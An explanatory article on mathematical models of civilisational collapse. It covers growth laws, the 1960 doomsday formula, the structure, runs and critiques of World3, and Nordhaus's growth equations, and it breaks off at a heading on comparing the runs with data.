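# Models of civilisational collapse that couple population, CO2 and temperature, and their World3 and HANDY ancestry

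## What the models track, and what threshold, overshoot and calibration mean

Models of civilisational collapse are systems of equations that track a society's population, its use of resources and, in newer versions, its effect on global temperature. Researchers use them to study whether a growing population levels off or crashes, and why. The line starts with World3, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran for the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics, 2014) is far smaller, with four equations for a society split into workers and an elite. In a third family, mostly from 2017 onwards, people warm the planet and the warming then reduces the population. Boris Dolgonosov's 2020 model combines population, CO2 and temperature with accumulated knowledge, and its fitted version puts humanity on the edge between survival and extinction.

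### Stocks, feedback and thresholds

All of these models use stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as people, forests or CO2 in the air. A flow is the rate at which something adds to or takes from a stock, such as births or deaths per year for the stock of people. At each small time step, the computer adds the inflows to each stock, subtracts the outflows and repeats the calculation from the new level.

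Feedback is a loop in which a change in one quantity has effects that strengthen or weaken that change. When a bathtub fills with its drain open, the rising water presses harder on the drain, which increases the outflow and slows the rise. Population growth involves feedback that strengthens the change, since more people have more children, who later have children of their own.

Left alone, the bath reaches a steady state, in which the modelled quantities no longer change because the drain removes water as fast as the tap adds it. This steady state is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out. If someone tips in a bucket of water, the surplus drains away. As the tap is opened wider, the water settles at higher levels, until the tap delivers more than the drain can carry even when the bath is full. Beyond that setting, the water cannot settle at any level and the bath overflows. The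 setting is a threshold, a value at which the long-run outcome switches from one kind to another. Here it is a value of a parameter, a number that stays fixed while the model runs.

A threshold can also be a level of the stock itself. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, discusses an equation for the growth of cities whose simplest form is dN/dt = −N/T + N²/C, where N is the number of residents, dN/dt is its rate of change, and T and C are constants. The two terms cancel at N = C/T, which is an unstable steady state. A city slightly below this size shrinks away, while one slightly above it grows explosively. Yakovenko finds no sign of such a threshold in the record of world population. The survival threshold in the knowledge-based model is therefore a claim about conditions not seen in that record.

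### Three laws of growth

The growth rate per head, r, is births minus deaths per person per year. The population N then changes as dN/dt = rN, and the three classic laws of growth differ only in how r changes as N rises.

| Law | Growth rate per head | Population at time t | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r, constant | N = N₀ e^(rt) | grows without limit, but is finite at every date |
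| Logistic | r₀(1 − N/K) | N = K / (1 + e^(−r₀(t − t₁))) | levels off at K |
| Hyperbolic | N/C | N = C / (D − t) | becomes infinite at the date D |

In the first row, N₀ is the population at time zero. An exponentially growing population doubles at fixed intervals. Yakovenko finds roughly this pattern in the human population between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, when each 2.7-fold increase took about 2,800 years.

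The logistic law, which Pierre Verhulst introduced in the nineteenth century, includes a limit K, called the carrying capacity, which is the largest population that the modelled environment can support indefinitely. The population N reaches half of K at date t₁. Growth slows as N approaches K and stops there, at a stable steady state. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in a dish follow the curve reasonably well.

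In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with population, so the curve goes to infinity at a finite date, D. The population N = C/(D − t) doubles whenever the time left until D halves. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit before D.

### The formula of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that the human population's growth rate rises with its size. They granted that crowding slows the growth of most species, whose members compete for food. But people can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole species acts as a single player in a game against nature, so more people would mean better technology and faster growth. They assumed that the growth rate rises as a power of the population, N, and fitted three numbers to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. This gave N = 1.79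 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99, where t is the year. The formula makes population infinite in late 2026, and the title gave the date as Friday, 13 November, the day and month of von Foerster's birthday. The fit put a margin of 5.5 years either way on that date. It missed the population estimates by about 7 per cent on average, over a span in which population had grown more than tenfold.

The formula rounds to N = 1.8 × 10¹¹ / (2026 − t). For 1960 the divisor is 66 and the formula gives 2.7 billion people, against a true figure of about 3 billion. By 1993 the divisor halves and the predicted population doubles to 5.5 billion, which is close to what happened. The next doubling should have taken sixteen and a half years and the one after that about eight. For 2020 the divisor is 6 and the formula gives 30 billion, about four times too many. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday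 for November 13, 2026* that world population was a little over 8 billion when the day came.

The formula held up for a surprisingly long time. Stuart Umpleby's list of papers on it includes a 1987 check titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway between 1960 and the predicted doomsday.

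Yet the assumption behind the formula had stopped holding thirty years earlier. In *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) plotted the yearly growth rate against population since 1800. The rate rose with population until the end of the 1940s, much as the hyperbolic law requires, but from 1962 it fell steadily while population kept rising. In 1960 the real population was about a tenth above the rounded curve and growing at about 2 per cent a year, where the formula called for 1.5. The change was therefore hard to see in the population total until slower growth had used up that lead. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3 per cent a year, a rate that world population has never approached.

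The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the formula left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. Von Foerster and his colleagues had raised this possibility, but as a remedy rather than a forecast. Their paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population constant by reducing the average family to slightly more than two children. Fertility has since come close to that level without any such device. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, gives the United Nations' 2024 figures as 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, with a projected population peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80 per cent. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the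 point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that it was meant tongue in cheek, to show that extrapolating from the past fails for a society able to regulate itself.

### Calibration and validation

Calibration means choosing parameter values so that a model reproduces past data. Validation means testing the model on data not used in the fitting. The 7 per cent error reported in 1960 is a calibration error, because it measures how closely a curve with three adjustable numbers fits the 24 points used to set them. The formula was first tested against censuses taken after 1958. It matched them for about three decades and then failed badly, so even a successful validation supports a model only under the conditions tested.

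Von Foerster and colleagues argued that their date could be trusted because earlier population figures would have pointed to it with growing accuracy. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They added that by 1960 the forecast extended only 4 per cent beyond the last observation. That percentage is measured in calendar years, but the growth rate in their law depends on population, which the forecast took from under 3 billion to infinity, far outside anything in the data. The convergence on one date showed that a single pattern had held for a long time, but not that it would continue at population sizes nobody had yet seen.

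Different parameter values can also fit the same past. Yakovenko cites a study by Johansen and Sornette, who took the population record up to 2000 and tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the singularity, the year when the formula gives an infinite population. All three gave decent fits, because a small change in the exponent offset the shift in the date. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, note that a fit to data far from the singularity has large errors in its parameters, however accurate the curve looks. They still regard the 1960 formula as the best description of the first 290 years of the industrial era, and they think population switched to another pattern about six decades ago. Yakovenko's own refit, with a cutoff that prevents infinity, has population peaking in 2030, half a century before the United Nations' date.

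Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model*, derive all three growth laws as approximations to a single equation. They conclude that each law can fit a limited period of history without being able to predict the next one. This warning applies even more to models of collapse, because modern records contain no collapse of the world population. A modeller can calibrate only on years of growth, so the part of the model that produces the crash goes untested.

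### How a late limit produces overshoot

Overshoot is growth past the carrying capacity, K, and it requires a limit that takes effect late. A population that follows the logistic law from a small beginning never overshoots, because its growth rate per person falls as the population grows, dropping by half at half of K and reaching zero at K.

An invented island shows how that can happen. Its forest holds 3,000 loads of standing timber and regrows 100 loads a year. Each inhabitant burns one load a year, so the carrying capacity is 100 people. Once the population passes 100, the islanders make up the shortfall by cutting into the standing timber, so nobody runs short until it is gone. If the population keeps growing by 3 per cent a year, the timber lasts about 37 years. By then 300 people live on an island that could support 100 at most, and in practice fewer, because a felled forest regrows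 more slowly.

Bradshaw and colleagues hold that humanity is in this position, with fossil fuels as the main stock. They estimate the population at which growth would stop by extending the decline in growth rates since 1962 to zero, which gives 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076. They put the population that Earth could sustain at about 2.5 billion, the population at which the growth rate peaked during its long rise. This second figure is open to doubt because they infer an ecological limit from a turning point in population growth, without measuring food, water or soil. They also cite an estimate that since 1970 human demand has exceeded what ecosystems regenerate, which is better evidence of overshoot.

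The severity of the fall depends on how far the population has overshot the carrying capacity and how abruptly the limit takes effect. As a worst case, Zaccone and Trachenko suddenly impose a carrying capacity of 2 billion on today's population of 8 billion. The logistic factor 1 − N/K is then 1 − 4 = −3, so the population at first shrinks three times as fast as it would have grown without a limit, and it halves by 2064. Because both the low capacity and the sudden onset are worst-case assumptions, the date illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. Modellers call a large, fast fall in population or output a collapse, though they do not agree on how large or how fast it has to be.

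## World3, 1972 to 2004: structure and main runs

The islanders are limited only by their forest, whereas the growing world economy in World3 runs up against several limits, most of which take effect late. When the modellers lifted one of these limits, the simulated world kept growing a little longer and then collapsed for a different reason.

### From Forrester's prototype to three books

World3 began with the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and civil servants that the Italian industrial manager Aurelio Peccei brought together in 1968. Its members wanted to study poverty, pollution, unemployment and similar problems as one connected system, but they lacked a method. In the summer of 1970 Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered them system dynamics, a technique he had founded for simulating stocks and feedback loops on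 a computer. He also had a prototype model of the whole world to show them, which he published in 1971 as *World Dynamics*. With money from the Volkswagen Foundation, a team of seventeen under Dennis Meadows then built World3 from the prototype. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) explained the model and its runs to general readers.

Three of the four authors published two further editions. For the 1992 book, *Beyond the Limits*, Meadows, Meadows and Randers recalibrated the model with two more decades of data and concluded that people were already using many resources, and releasing many pollutants, faster than the planet could sustain. An appendix to the third edition, *The limits to growth* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 2004), describes the changes that turned World3 into World3-03. The new version added two indicators, human welfare and the ecological footprint,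 which is the area of land needed to supply a society and absorb its waste. According to *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), the 2004 team also made its assumptions about technical progress more optimistic. The five sectors stayed the same.

### Patterns, not dates

The runs were meant to show which pattern of behaviour the world would tend towards as it neared its limits. Meadows and colleagues list four possibilities in the 1992 edition. Growth can continue if the limits are far away or receding. It can level off smoothly if society receives accurate warnings and responds at once. If the warnings or the response come late, the population and economy overshoot, then swing above and below the limit if the environment recovers quickly from damage, or collapse if the damage is irreversible. Whether World3 reaches a steady state or crashes therefore depends on how late the limits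 act and whether overuse destroys what people depend on.

Meadows and colleagues compared their task to predicting the flight of a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can tell that it will rise, slow down and fall, but working out where and when it will land takes far more information. They wrote that the output was "not meaningful" as exact predictions, and left the vertical scales off their graphs to discourage readers from taking numbers from them. But they argued that the pattern was robust because the arrangement of feedback loops mattered more than the exact numbers, so even large changes in the inputs would shift the date of a collapse without preventing it. Critics began to dispute this within a year.

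### Five sectors and the loops between them

Each sector has a main stock. World3 has no countries and no separate groups of rich and poor, and it treats all metals and fuels as a single generalised resource.

| Sector | Main stock | What adds to it | What takes from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People | Births | Deaths |
| Industry | Factories and machines | Investment | Wear and obsolescence |
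| Food | Cultivated land | Clearing of new land | Erosion, building on farmland |
| Non-renewable resources | Metals and fuels in the ground | Nothing | Extraction |
| Persistent pollution | Long-lived harmful substances | Releases from industry and farming | Natural breakdown |

Two feedback loops drive growth in World3. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, part of which is invested in new factories. In the 1960s, world industrial output grew by about 7 per cent a year and population by about 2 per cent.

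The loops that oppose growth mostly work by diverting capital from industrial investment. When population rises, food per head falls, which would eventually raise the death rate, but the simulated economy first puts more of its output into tractors, irrigation and fertiliser. Food production recovers, and industry has less to invest in itself. Industrial output also uses up resources in the ground, and as the stock shrinks, extracting the same amount takes more capital. Pollution from factories and farms shortens lives directly and also reduces harvests, so farming needs still more capital.

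Another loop could end population growth gently. As industrial output per head rises, people want smaller families, and better services give them access to birth control. The modellers based this link on the lower birth rates of richer countries and assumed that family preferences take a generation or two to adjust. Rising wealth also improves food and health care, which lowers the death rate before the birth rate falls.

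The model has about a hundred such links, many of them curves rather than simple proportions. Some rest on reasonable data. In 1970, for example, industrial output and resource use per head in the United States were both about seven times the world average. The team assumed that other countries would follow the American path as they grew richer, with resource use per head rising steeply and then levelling off. They had almost no data on how pollution affects life expectancy, so they assumed that ten times the 1970 level of pollution would do almost nothing and a hundred times would do great harm. They tried several curves, found the same overall pattern, and kept one they considered conservative.

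### Where the delays come from

Children take about fifteen years to reach childbearing age. Because a fast-growing population is young, it can keep growing for up to 70 years after average family size falls below replacement level. Large industrial plants take years to build. Pollutants travel through air, water, soil and food before they reach people, and some carcinogens may then take twenty years to cause symptoms.

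Meadows and colleagues illustrated the effect of such delays with a separate model of the insecticide DDT. They simulated a world that began cutting DDT use in 1970 and stopped completely by 2000. The amount of DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years after the cuts began and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. A society that waits for visible harm before acting will therefore see the harm get worse for some time afterwards.

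Delays do more damage in a system that changes quickly. A quantity growing at 7 per cent a year almost quadruples in twenty years, so if releases of a pollutant grew at that rate and took twenty years to cause harm, they would be nearly four times as large by the time anyone noticed. Large reserves make the problem worse. According to a passage from the 1992 edition, quoted by Slaughter (2010) in *Evaluating 'overshoot and collapse' futures*, a society that judges its position by whether supplies are available, and not by how fast they are shrinking, will overshoot further the more it has in store.

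*A Synopsis* of the 2004 edition, by Meadows, Randers and Meadows, explains that World3 assumes markets direct new investment to competing needs essentially without delay, so slow markets do not cause the model's overshoot. The remaining delays come from biology, chemistry and construction, and from the time people take to change their habits.

### The standard run

In its baseline run, the 1972 team assumed no great change in human values or in the way the world economy had worked since 1900. The simulation starts in 1900 with 1.6 billion people and reaches 3.5 billion in 1970, close to the real total. By then only about 5 per cent of the resources have been used, and the rest would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use.

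But the rate of use keeps rising. In the 1992 edition's version of this run, the resources remaining in 1990 would last 110 years at that year's rate of use. Over the next thirty years population grows by 50 per cent and industrial output by 85 per cent, so resource use doubles. If use grows steadily, it consumes about 43 years' worth of resources at the 1990 rate by 2020. The remaining 67 years' worth would last about 33 years at the doubled rate. The book's own figure for 2020 is 30 years.

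Resource scarcity starts the decline, although the resource stock never runs out. Mines and wells keep producing but need more and more machinery and energy, which leaves less capital to replace worn-out factories. For example, if an economy has 100 units of capital, loses 5 a year to wear and invests 12, its capital grows by 7 per cent a year. If extraction comes to absorb 8 of the 12, only 4 remain to replace the 5 that wear out, and the rest of industry starts to shrink. In World3 this decline spreads to farming, which depends on industrial fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and to hospitals and other services.

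Population keeps rising for some years after industry starts to decline, because there are so many young people and families are slow to change their plans. Meadows and colleagues note in the graph's caption that pollution also keeps increasing for a while. Then the lack of food and medical care raises the death rate, and population falls.

The 1972 book gives no dates for these events, but later authors have read them off the graph. According to Turner (2014), industrial output per head starts to fall sharply in about 2015, the death rate rises from 2020, and population falls after about 2030. In the 1992 version, pollution and erosion have already begun to damage farmland soon after 2000, so agriculture and mining compete for the same capital. Total food production in that version also starts to fall after 2015. The 2004 version has population peaking at more than 7 billion in about 2030.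 Output and food therefore start to fall roughly fifteen years before population does.

None of the three books uses a numerical definition of collapse. The 1972 book describes a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) explains that collapse here means later generations would be much worse off than earlier ones, not that humanity would go extinct. According to Slaughter, Jørgen Randers, one of the original authors, later proposed defining collapse as at least a billion people losing at least half of something they hold dear within twenty years.

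The falling part of the World3 curves is the least reliable, as in any model built on data from years of growth. The 1972 team expected people to change their habits in a decline but could not guess how, so they did not try to model those changes. They considered each run valid only until growth stops.

### Why more resources move the collapse to pollution

The team also ran the model with twice the standard run's resource stock, since the world may have more resources than they had assumed. A formula in the 1972 book shows that this adds little time. If a resource would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, it lasts ln(rs + 1)/r years. With 4 per cent growth, roughly the book's figure for oil, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts 76. Doubling the stock adds about as much time as it takes for use to double.

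In the model, the extra years change the cause of the collapse. Extraction needs little capital for longer, so investment in new factories continues, and in the 2004 version industry grows for another twenty years. Pollution emissions grow with it until they overwhelm the natural processes that break pollutants down, and pollution then rises sharply. Harvests fall on the polluted land, heavy investment goes into repairing farms, and hunger and ill health reduce the population. Resources are also badly depleted, since the additional growth has consumed most of the extra supply.

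The 1972 team went on to add technical improvements, starting in 1975, and recorded what stopped growth in each case.

| Assumptions | What stops growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Doubled resources | Pollution |
| Also, use of newly mined resources per unit of output cut to a quarter | Pollution |
| Also, pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage, once farmland runs out |
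| Also, doubled crop yields | Pollution, because industry has grown fourfold |
| Perfect birth control in place of the doubled yields | Food shortage, about twenty years later |
| Doubled yields and perfect birth control together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution at once |

All of these runs end in decline before 2100. The run with doubled yields comes closest to success, with world industrial output per person briefly nearly reaching the 1970 US level. This growth then offsets the pollution controls, because four times as much industry at a quarter of the pollution per unit releases as much pollution as before.

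These results depend on the assumption that industry keeps growing for as long as it can. In the 2004 edition, the run with the most complete package of technologies has a milder outcome. Population settles at just under 8 billion, and human welfare at the end of the century is about the same as in 2000. Industrial output still declines from about 2040, because the simulated society spends so much on protecting itself from hunger, pollution, erosion and scarcity that too little is left for investment. The Club of Rome article classes this as a moderate decline rather than a collapse.

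### What a stable run requires

The 1972 team looked for a steady state by constraining the two growth loops, population and capital. They first set births equal to deaths from 1975 and left industrial growth unconstrained. Income per head rose sharply until resources ran short. Holding capital constant while population grew also failed to produce a steady state. Fixing population from 1975 and capital from 1985 prevented the collapse, but resource shortages eventually lowered the living standard.

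A lasting steady state in World3 needed both limits on growth and the technology. The team cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter of 1970 levels, moved spending from goods to education and health, gave priority to food for everyone and soil care, and made machinery last longer. They let capital grow until 1990. Population then stayed only slightly above its early-1970s level, with more than twice as much food per person and an average lifetime of nearly 70 years. Average income was about $1,800, half the American figure at the time and three times the world average. Resources still declined, but slowly enough for industry to adapt.

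*The Limits to Growth* conceded that nobody can order births to equal deaths, so it also tested a gentler version. In this run, every couple has effective birth control and wants two children on average, and the economy aims to hold output per head at about its 1975 level. The run remained stable, with a larger population and fewer goods per person than the stricter version. When the same policies began in 2000 instead, the modelled world used as much of its resources in the 25 years of delay as the earlier run had used in 125.

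Partial measures do not prevent decline in the later editions either. In the 2004 version, a worldwide two-child family from 2002 lowers the population peak by less than a tenth, to 7.5 billion in 2040. Each person is better off, but industry grows faster, and pollution causes industry to decline from 2040. When the modellers add a ceiling on industrial output per head, more than 7 billion people have an adequate living standard for almost thirty years before a long decline. The run ends in a steady state, with nearly 8 billion people, only when they also add cleaner and more efficient technology.

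| Edition | Start of the policies | Population in the stable run | Result of a different start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1995 | Just under 8 billion | Twenty years later: collapse |
| 2004 | 2002 | Nearly 8 billion | Twenty years earlier: just over 6 billion, with less pollution |

In the 1992 run, technology cuts resource use per unit of output by 80 per cent and pollution by 90 per cent by 2100. The technology requires capital and takes twenty years to develop. The simulated society has enough capital for it because it no longer uses that capital for rapid growth. Half the original resources are still in the ground in 2100.

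In all three editions, an earlier start leads to a better steady state, but the date when it becomes too late differs. A start in 2000 left resources severely depleted in the 1972 model, while a start in 2002 was early enough in the 2004 model, which had different numbers and stronger technology, so the last safe date is as sensitive to the assumptions as the date of collapse.

### Carbon dioxide inside the pollution stock

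*The Limits to Growth* (1972) reported that burning fossil fuels released about 20 billion tons of CO2 a year, that around half stayed in the air, and that nobody knew how much people could release without changing the climate irreversibly. World3 did not model CO2 separately. Its pollution stock represented long-lived, globally distributed substances such as lead, mercury, asbestos, pesticides and radioactive isotopes, and the team stated that they did not specifically treat climate. *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004) counted greenhouse gases among the most intractable wastes, but World3 still had only two aggregate pollutants and no variable for temperature.

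Later readers have given CO2 a larger role. Branderhorst treats the doubled-resource run as a collapse through pollution that includes climate change. This is a fair reading of the mechanism, since in both the run and climate change, society has enough fuel to burn and the environment cannot absorb the waste. On this reading, the two main runs differ in whether fuel becomes expensive before its waste becomes dangerous, which matters for any climate model.

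However, World3's pollution numbers do not carry over to CO2. The model measures pollution as a multiple of its 1970 level, and its life expectancy curve shows almost no harm at ten times that level. CO2 in 1970 was about 325 parts per million, some 45 above the pre-industrial 280. Ten times that excess would raise CO2 to about 730 parts per million, enough for roughly 4 °C of warming on the common estimate of 3 °C per doubling. Applying the World3 curve to CO2 would imply almost no harm to health at that concentration, although the model also lets pollution reduce harvests.

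World3's pollution variable has no single real-world counterpart, so Branderhorst used CO2 and plastic as stand-ins to compare it with data. The models that couple population to climate have a separate equation for temperature, so their builders can check the simulated warming against thermometer records.

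## World3 disputed, compared with data and refitted, 1973 to 2026

Critics attacked World3's assumptions within a year of the 1972 book. They doubted that its builders had enough data and argued that technology and substitution could keep growth going. Systematic comparisons of its runs with data began only in 2008, and in 2023 a German group used a computer search to refit its parameters. This work has not settled whether the world is heading for the collapse in the standard run, partly because World3's runs hardly differ before about 2020.

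### The Sussex group on technology and sensitivity

The most detailed early critique, *Models of Doom* (1973), came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* rates it the most carefully argued rebuttal and notes that it is longer than the book it evaluates. The American edition included a reply from the Meadows team.

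Sam Cole, a mathematical physicist in the group, examined the data behind the equations. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, a 2026 essay, reports that he found World3 had three times as many equations as Forrester's prototype, World2, but no better data. The only real data he could identify in World2 were the world populations of 1900 and 1970. The World3 team had often inferred how a quantity changes over time from differences between countries at a single date. This can mislead, because a country that industrialises late can use newer technology and may need less metal and fuel than the United States did at the same income.

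Cole and the mathematician Robert Curnow also found that the results depended heavily on the chosen parameters and became inconsistent when the model separated developed from developing countries. They concluded that the assumptions produced the collapse, since the models included no way for society to adapt as a limit approached. The model collapsed in 1970 when it was started in 1850 instead of 1900, and it gave unrealistic figures for the past when run backwards.

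The backward run is weaker evidence than the 1850 start. Different water levels in a draining bath converge over time, so in reverse they spread apart and a small error becomes a large one. Any model with stable feedback has this problem when run backwards. The 1850 run is harder to dismiss because it went forwards. If relationships drawn from the twentieth century fail when applied fifty years earlier, they may also fail fifty years ahead. The writer Kevin Kelly later pointed out that starts in 1600 and 1800 also lead to collapse about a century on. Donella Meadows acknowledged that World3 could not simulate the transition from the Industrial Revolution to whatever comes after it.

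The group's other main objection was that World3 underestimated people's ability to overcome shortages through invention. Branderhorst answers that several runs included very optimistic assumptions about technology and still ended in decline. But each improvement in the 1972 runs was a single step, which continued industrial growth could cancel out. If pollution per unit of output instead fell by 4 per cent every year while industry grew by 4 per cent, total pollution would not rise.

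The disagreement is therefore about whether technical progress continues and what it costs. The decline is milder in the 2004 technology run, where improvements arrive gradually and use up capital. This supports the Sussex group's view that the outcome depends largely on how the model treats technology.

Other researchers confirmed in the 1970s that fairly small parameter changes could alter World3's path. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher who has tested the model against data, reran it in 2013 with the changes that critics had used. The path shifted, but the simulated world still overshot and collapsed. Turner tested only those changes, so other combinations might avoid the collapse.

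### Nordhaus on missing data, and Forrester's reply

The economist William Nordhaus's first attack was on World2. In "Measurement without Data" (1973), he counted its 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships and wrote that not one of them came from data or empirical studies. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 in a different journal, *Policy Sciences*. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends the model, sides with them in *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018).

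Nordhaus's clearest example was a plot of birth rates against income for several countries, beside a curve that he called Forrester's assumption. The curve matched the data badly. Forrester answered that it showed the effect of material living standards alone, with food, crowding and pollution held constant, whereas all of these vary in the real data. When he ran the complete model, birth rates fell with income roughly as they do in the data.

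This reply refutes the comparison in Nordhaus's graph, because the two curves measured different things. It supports World2 less strongly, because many models could reproduce a pattern as broad as birth rates falling as income rises.

Bardi also defends the method in general, pointing out that the modellers set their constants from historical data, although they left the data off their graphs. He compares them with Newton, who proposed a law of gravity he found plausible and only afterwards adjusted its constant to match the planets. Newton's example shows that a good equation need not come from curve-fitting, but astronomers accepted his law because it then matched a great many observations. World2 and World3 had no comparable record in 1973.

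By 1992 Nordhaus had softened the charge. He wrote that the 1972 team had not tried to estimate its behavioural equations statistically, although it seemed to have calibrated some of them, such as the population equation. He also praised the model's documentation. One of the modellers, quoted by EncycloReader, expressed fairly high confidence in the feedback loops but conceded that some of the numbers were "pure guesses". The same passage lists doubtful assumptions, including that each unit of capital always yields the same output and that labour contributes little to production.

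The model's uncertain numbers matter more when it is used for policy than when it is used for general understanding. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, written for the RAND Corporation, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Dennis Meadows overstated the case for using their model as a policy tool.

### Substitution and the quarter of one per cent

Nordhaus's second critique set out exactly what has to be true for growth to continue. In *Lethal Model 2* (1992), a review of *Beyond the Limits*, he replaced World3 with a single equation for world output:

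Y = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

Y is output, L is labour, R is the natural resources used each year, T is land, K is capital and H is the level of technology. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. Land is fixed, capital grows in step with output, and people use a constant fraction of the remaining resources each year, so R shrinks steadily at a rate μ. If population grows at a rate n and technology improves at a rate h, output per head grows at

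g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1μ) / 0.8

The term 0.2n is the drag from more people sharing the same land and resources, and 0.1μ is the drag from depletion. The formula divides by 0.8 because some of the extra output is invested in more capital. With Nordhaus's values of 1 per cent for n and 0.5 per cent for μ, the two drags add up to 0.25 per cent a year. The last two columns follow from his formula.

| Technical progress per year | Growth of output per head per year | Output per head after a century |
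|---|---|---|
| None | −0.31 per cent | 0.73 times the starting level |
| 0.25 per cent | 0 | Unchanged |
| 1 per cent | 0.94 per cent | 2.6 times |
| 2 per cent | 2.2 per cent | 8.9 times |

Living standards therefore rise if the rate of progress is above 0.25 per cent and fall if it is below. Developed countries had historically achieved 1 to 2 per cent. World3 excluded continuing progress of this kind, and Nordhaus concluded that this omission accounted for the model's pessimistic results.

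The result depends on the form of the equation, which lets labour and capital replace resources without limit. Nordhaus accepted that some inputs may be essential, meaning that each unit of output needs a minimum amount of them. He listed four "lethal conditions", each leading to stagnation or decline if technology does not offset it. The conditions are that resources are essential and run down, that land is essential for food, that population rises with income until wages are only enough for subsistence, and that pollution accumulates in proportion to output until it reaches a catastrophic level. He wrote that a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it", and that critics would have gone too far if they called the pessimistic outcome impossible.

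The pollution condition is a forerunner of the climate models. If a stock of pollution P grows by v for each unit of output and nature removes a fraction a of it each year, the largest output that keeps P below a catastrophic level P* is aP*/v. Nordhaus applied this to CO2, supposing that a doubling of the amount in the air, or about 600 billion extra tons of carbon, would be catastrophic. Carbon's residence time in the air is about 120 years, so nature would remove 5 billion tons a year at that level. Only about two-thirds of emissions add to the stock in the air, so the world could emit 7.5 billion tons a year, a quarter more than in 1992. He presented this as an illustration and stressed that nobody had shown its premises to be realistic.

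However, his equation contains no delays, so it cannot produce overshoot. Without technical progress, its output per head falls by about a quarter over a century, whereas industrial output per head in the 1992 standard run falls by 95 per cent from its peak. Nordhaus said he had largely ignored overshoot, which he regarded as unsurprising in such a large system of equations. His threshold shows when long-run growth is possible, but not whether a limit that takes effect late could cause a crash.

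### What prices show

World3 has no prices, and economists such as Robert Solow regarded this as a serious flaw. As a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to use less, look for more and find substitutes. The Meadows team answered that the model already lets investment move almost without delay to wherever it is needed. Branderhorst adds that Solow expected scarcity to create public demand for higher taxes on resources. But governments still subsidise fossil fuels, and she cites an estimate that these subsidies equal 6.5 per cent of world output.

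Nordhaus tested for scarcity by dividing each resource's price in the United States by the average wage. By this measure, oil and coal became at least five times cheaper between 1880 and 1970. Over the last century, the prices of the four major metal ores he studied fell by 1.6 to 2.4 per cent a year, and the price of farmland also fell. Only standing timber became more expensive, by 1.5 per cent a year from 1910. The long decline stopped around 1970, and most prices then held steady or rose, though nearly all fell again in the 1980s. He concluded that resources had shown no major turn towards scarcity.

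A falling price shows that a resource has become easier to obtain relative to labour, but not how much of it remains. In World3's standard run, people had used only about 5 per cent of the resources by 1970. The model would therefore lead one to expect cheap materials before 1970, so the century of them that Nordhaus documented cannot distinguish his view from the Meadows team's.

He also compared a future in which resources become scarcer with one in which they remain abundant at current prices. Scarcity and pollution together would reduce world output in 2050 by about 19 per cent, or annual growth by 0.31 percentage points. Energy accounted for about half of the lost output and greenhouse warming for 2 percentage points of it. The economist Martin Weitzman was more optimistic, estimating that technical progress was perhaps 40 times what was needed to make up for resource depletion.

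The two sides sometimes measured different things. *Beyond the Limits* recommended an industrial output of $350 per person and compared the resulting comfort with Europe's in 1990. Nordhaus treated the figure as total income and said it would mean the living standards of Somalia or Chad. Dennis Meadows replied that it referred to consumer goods, in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that this raised the implied income to about $1,900, still far below the $20,170 of the rich countries. Meadows had reason to object, because World3 calculates services separately from industrial output, but the book had encouraged the misreading by using a term with no equivalent in national accounts.

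Finally, Nordhaus disputed the claim that World3's pattern was robust even if its dates were not. He built a small model in which birth rates rise with income and people work during one of three stages of life. With no diminishing returns, output per head grew exponentially. With one set of diminishing returns it rose and fell regularly, and with slightly different values it became chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start led to very different paths. Changing the numbers in this model therefore changed the pattern as well as the timing. But he did not show that World3 itself behaves chaotically, and Turner's reruns with the critics' parameters still produced overshoot and collapse.

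### Comparing the runs with data

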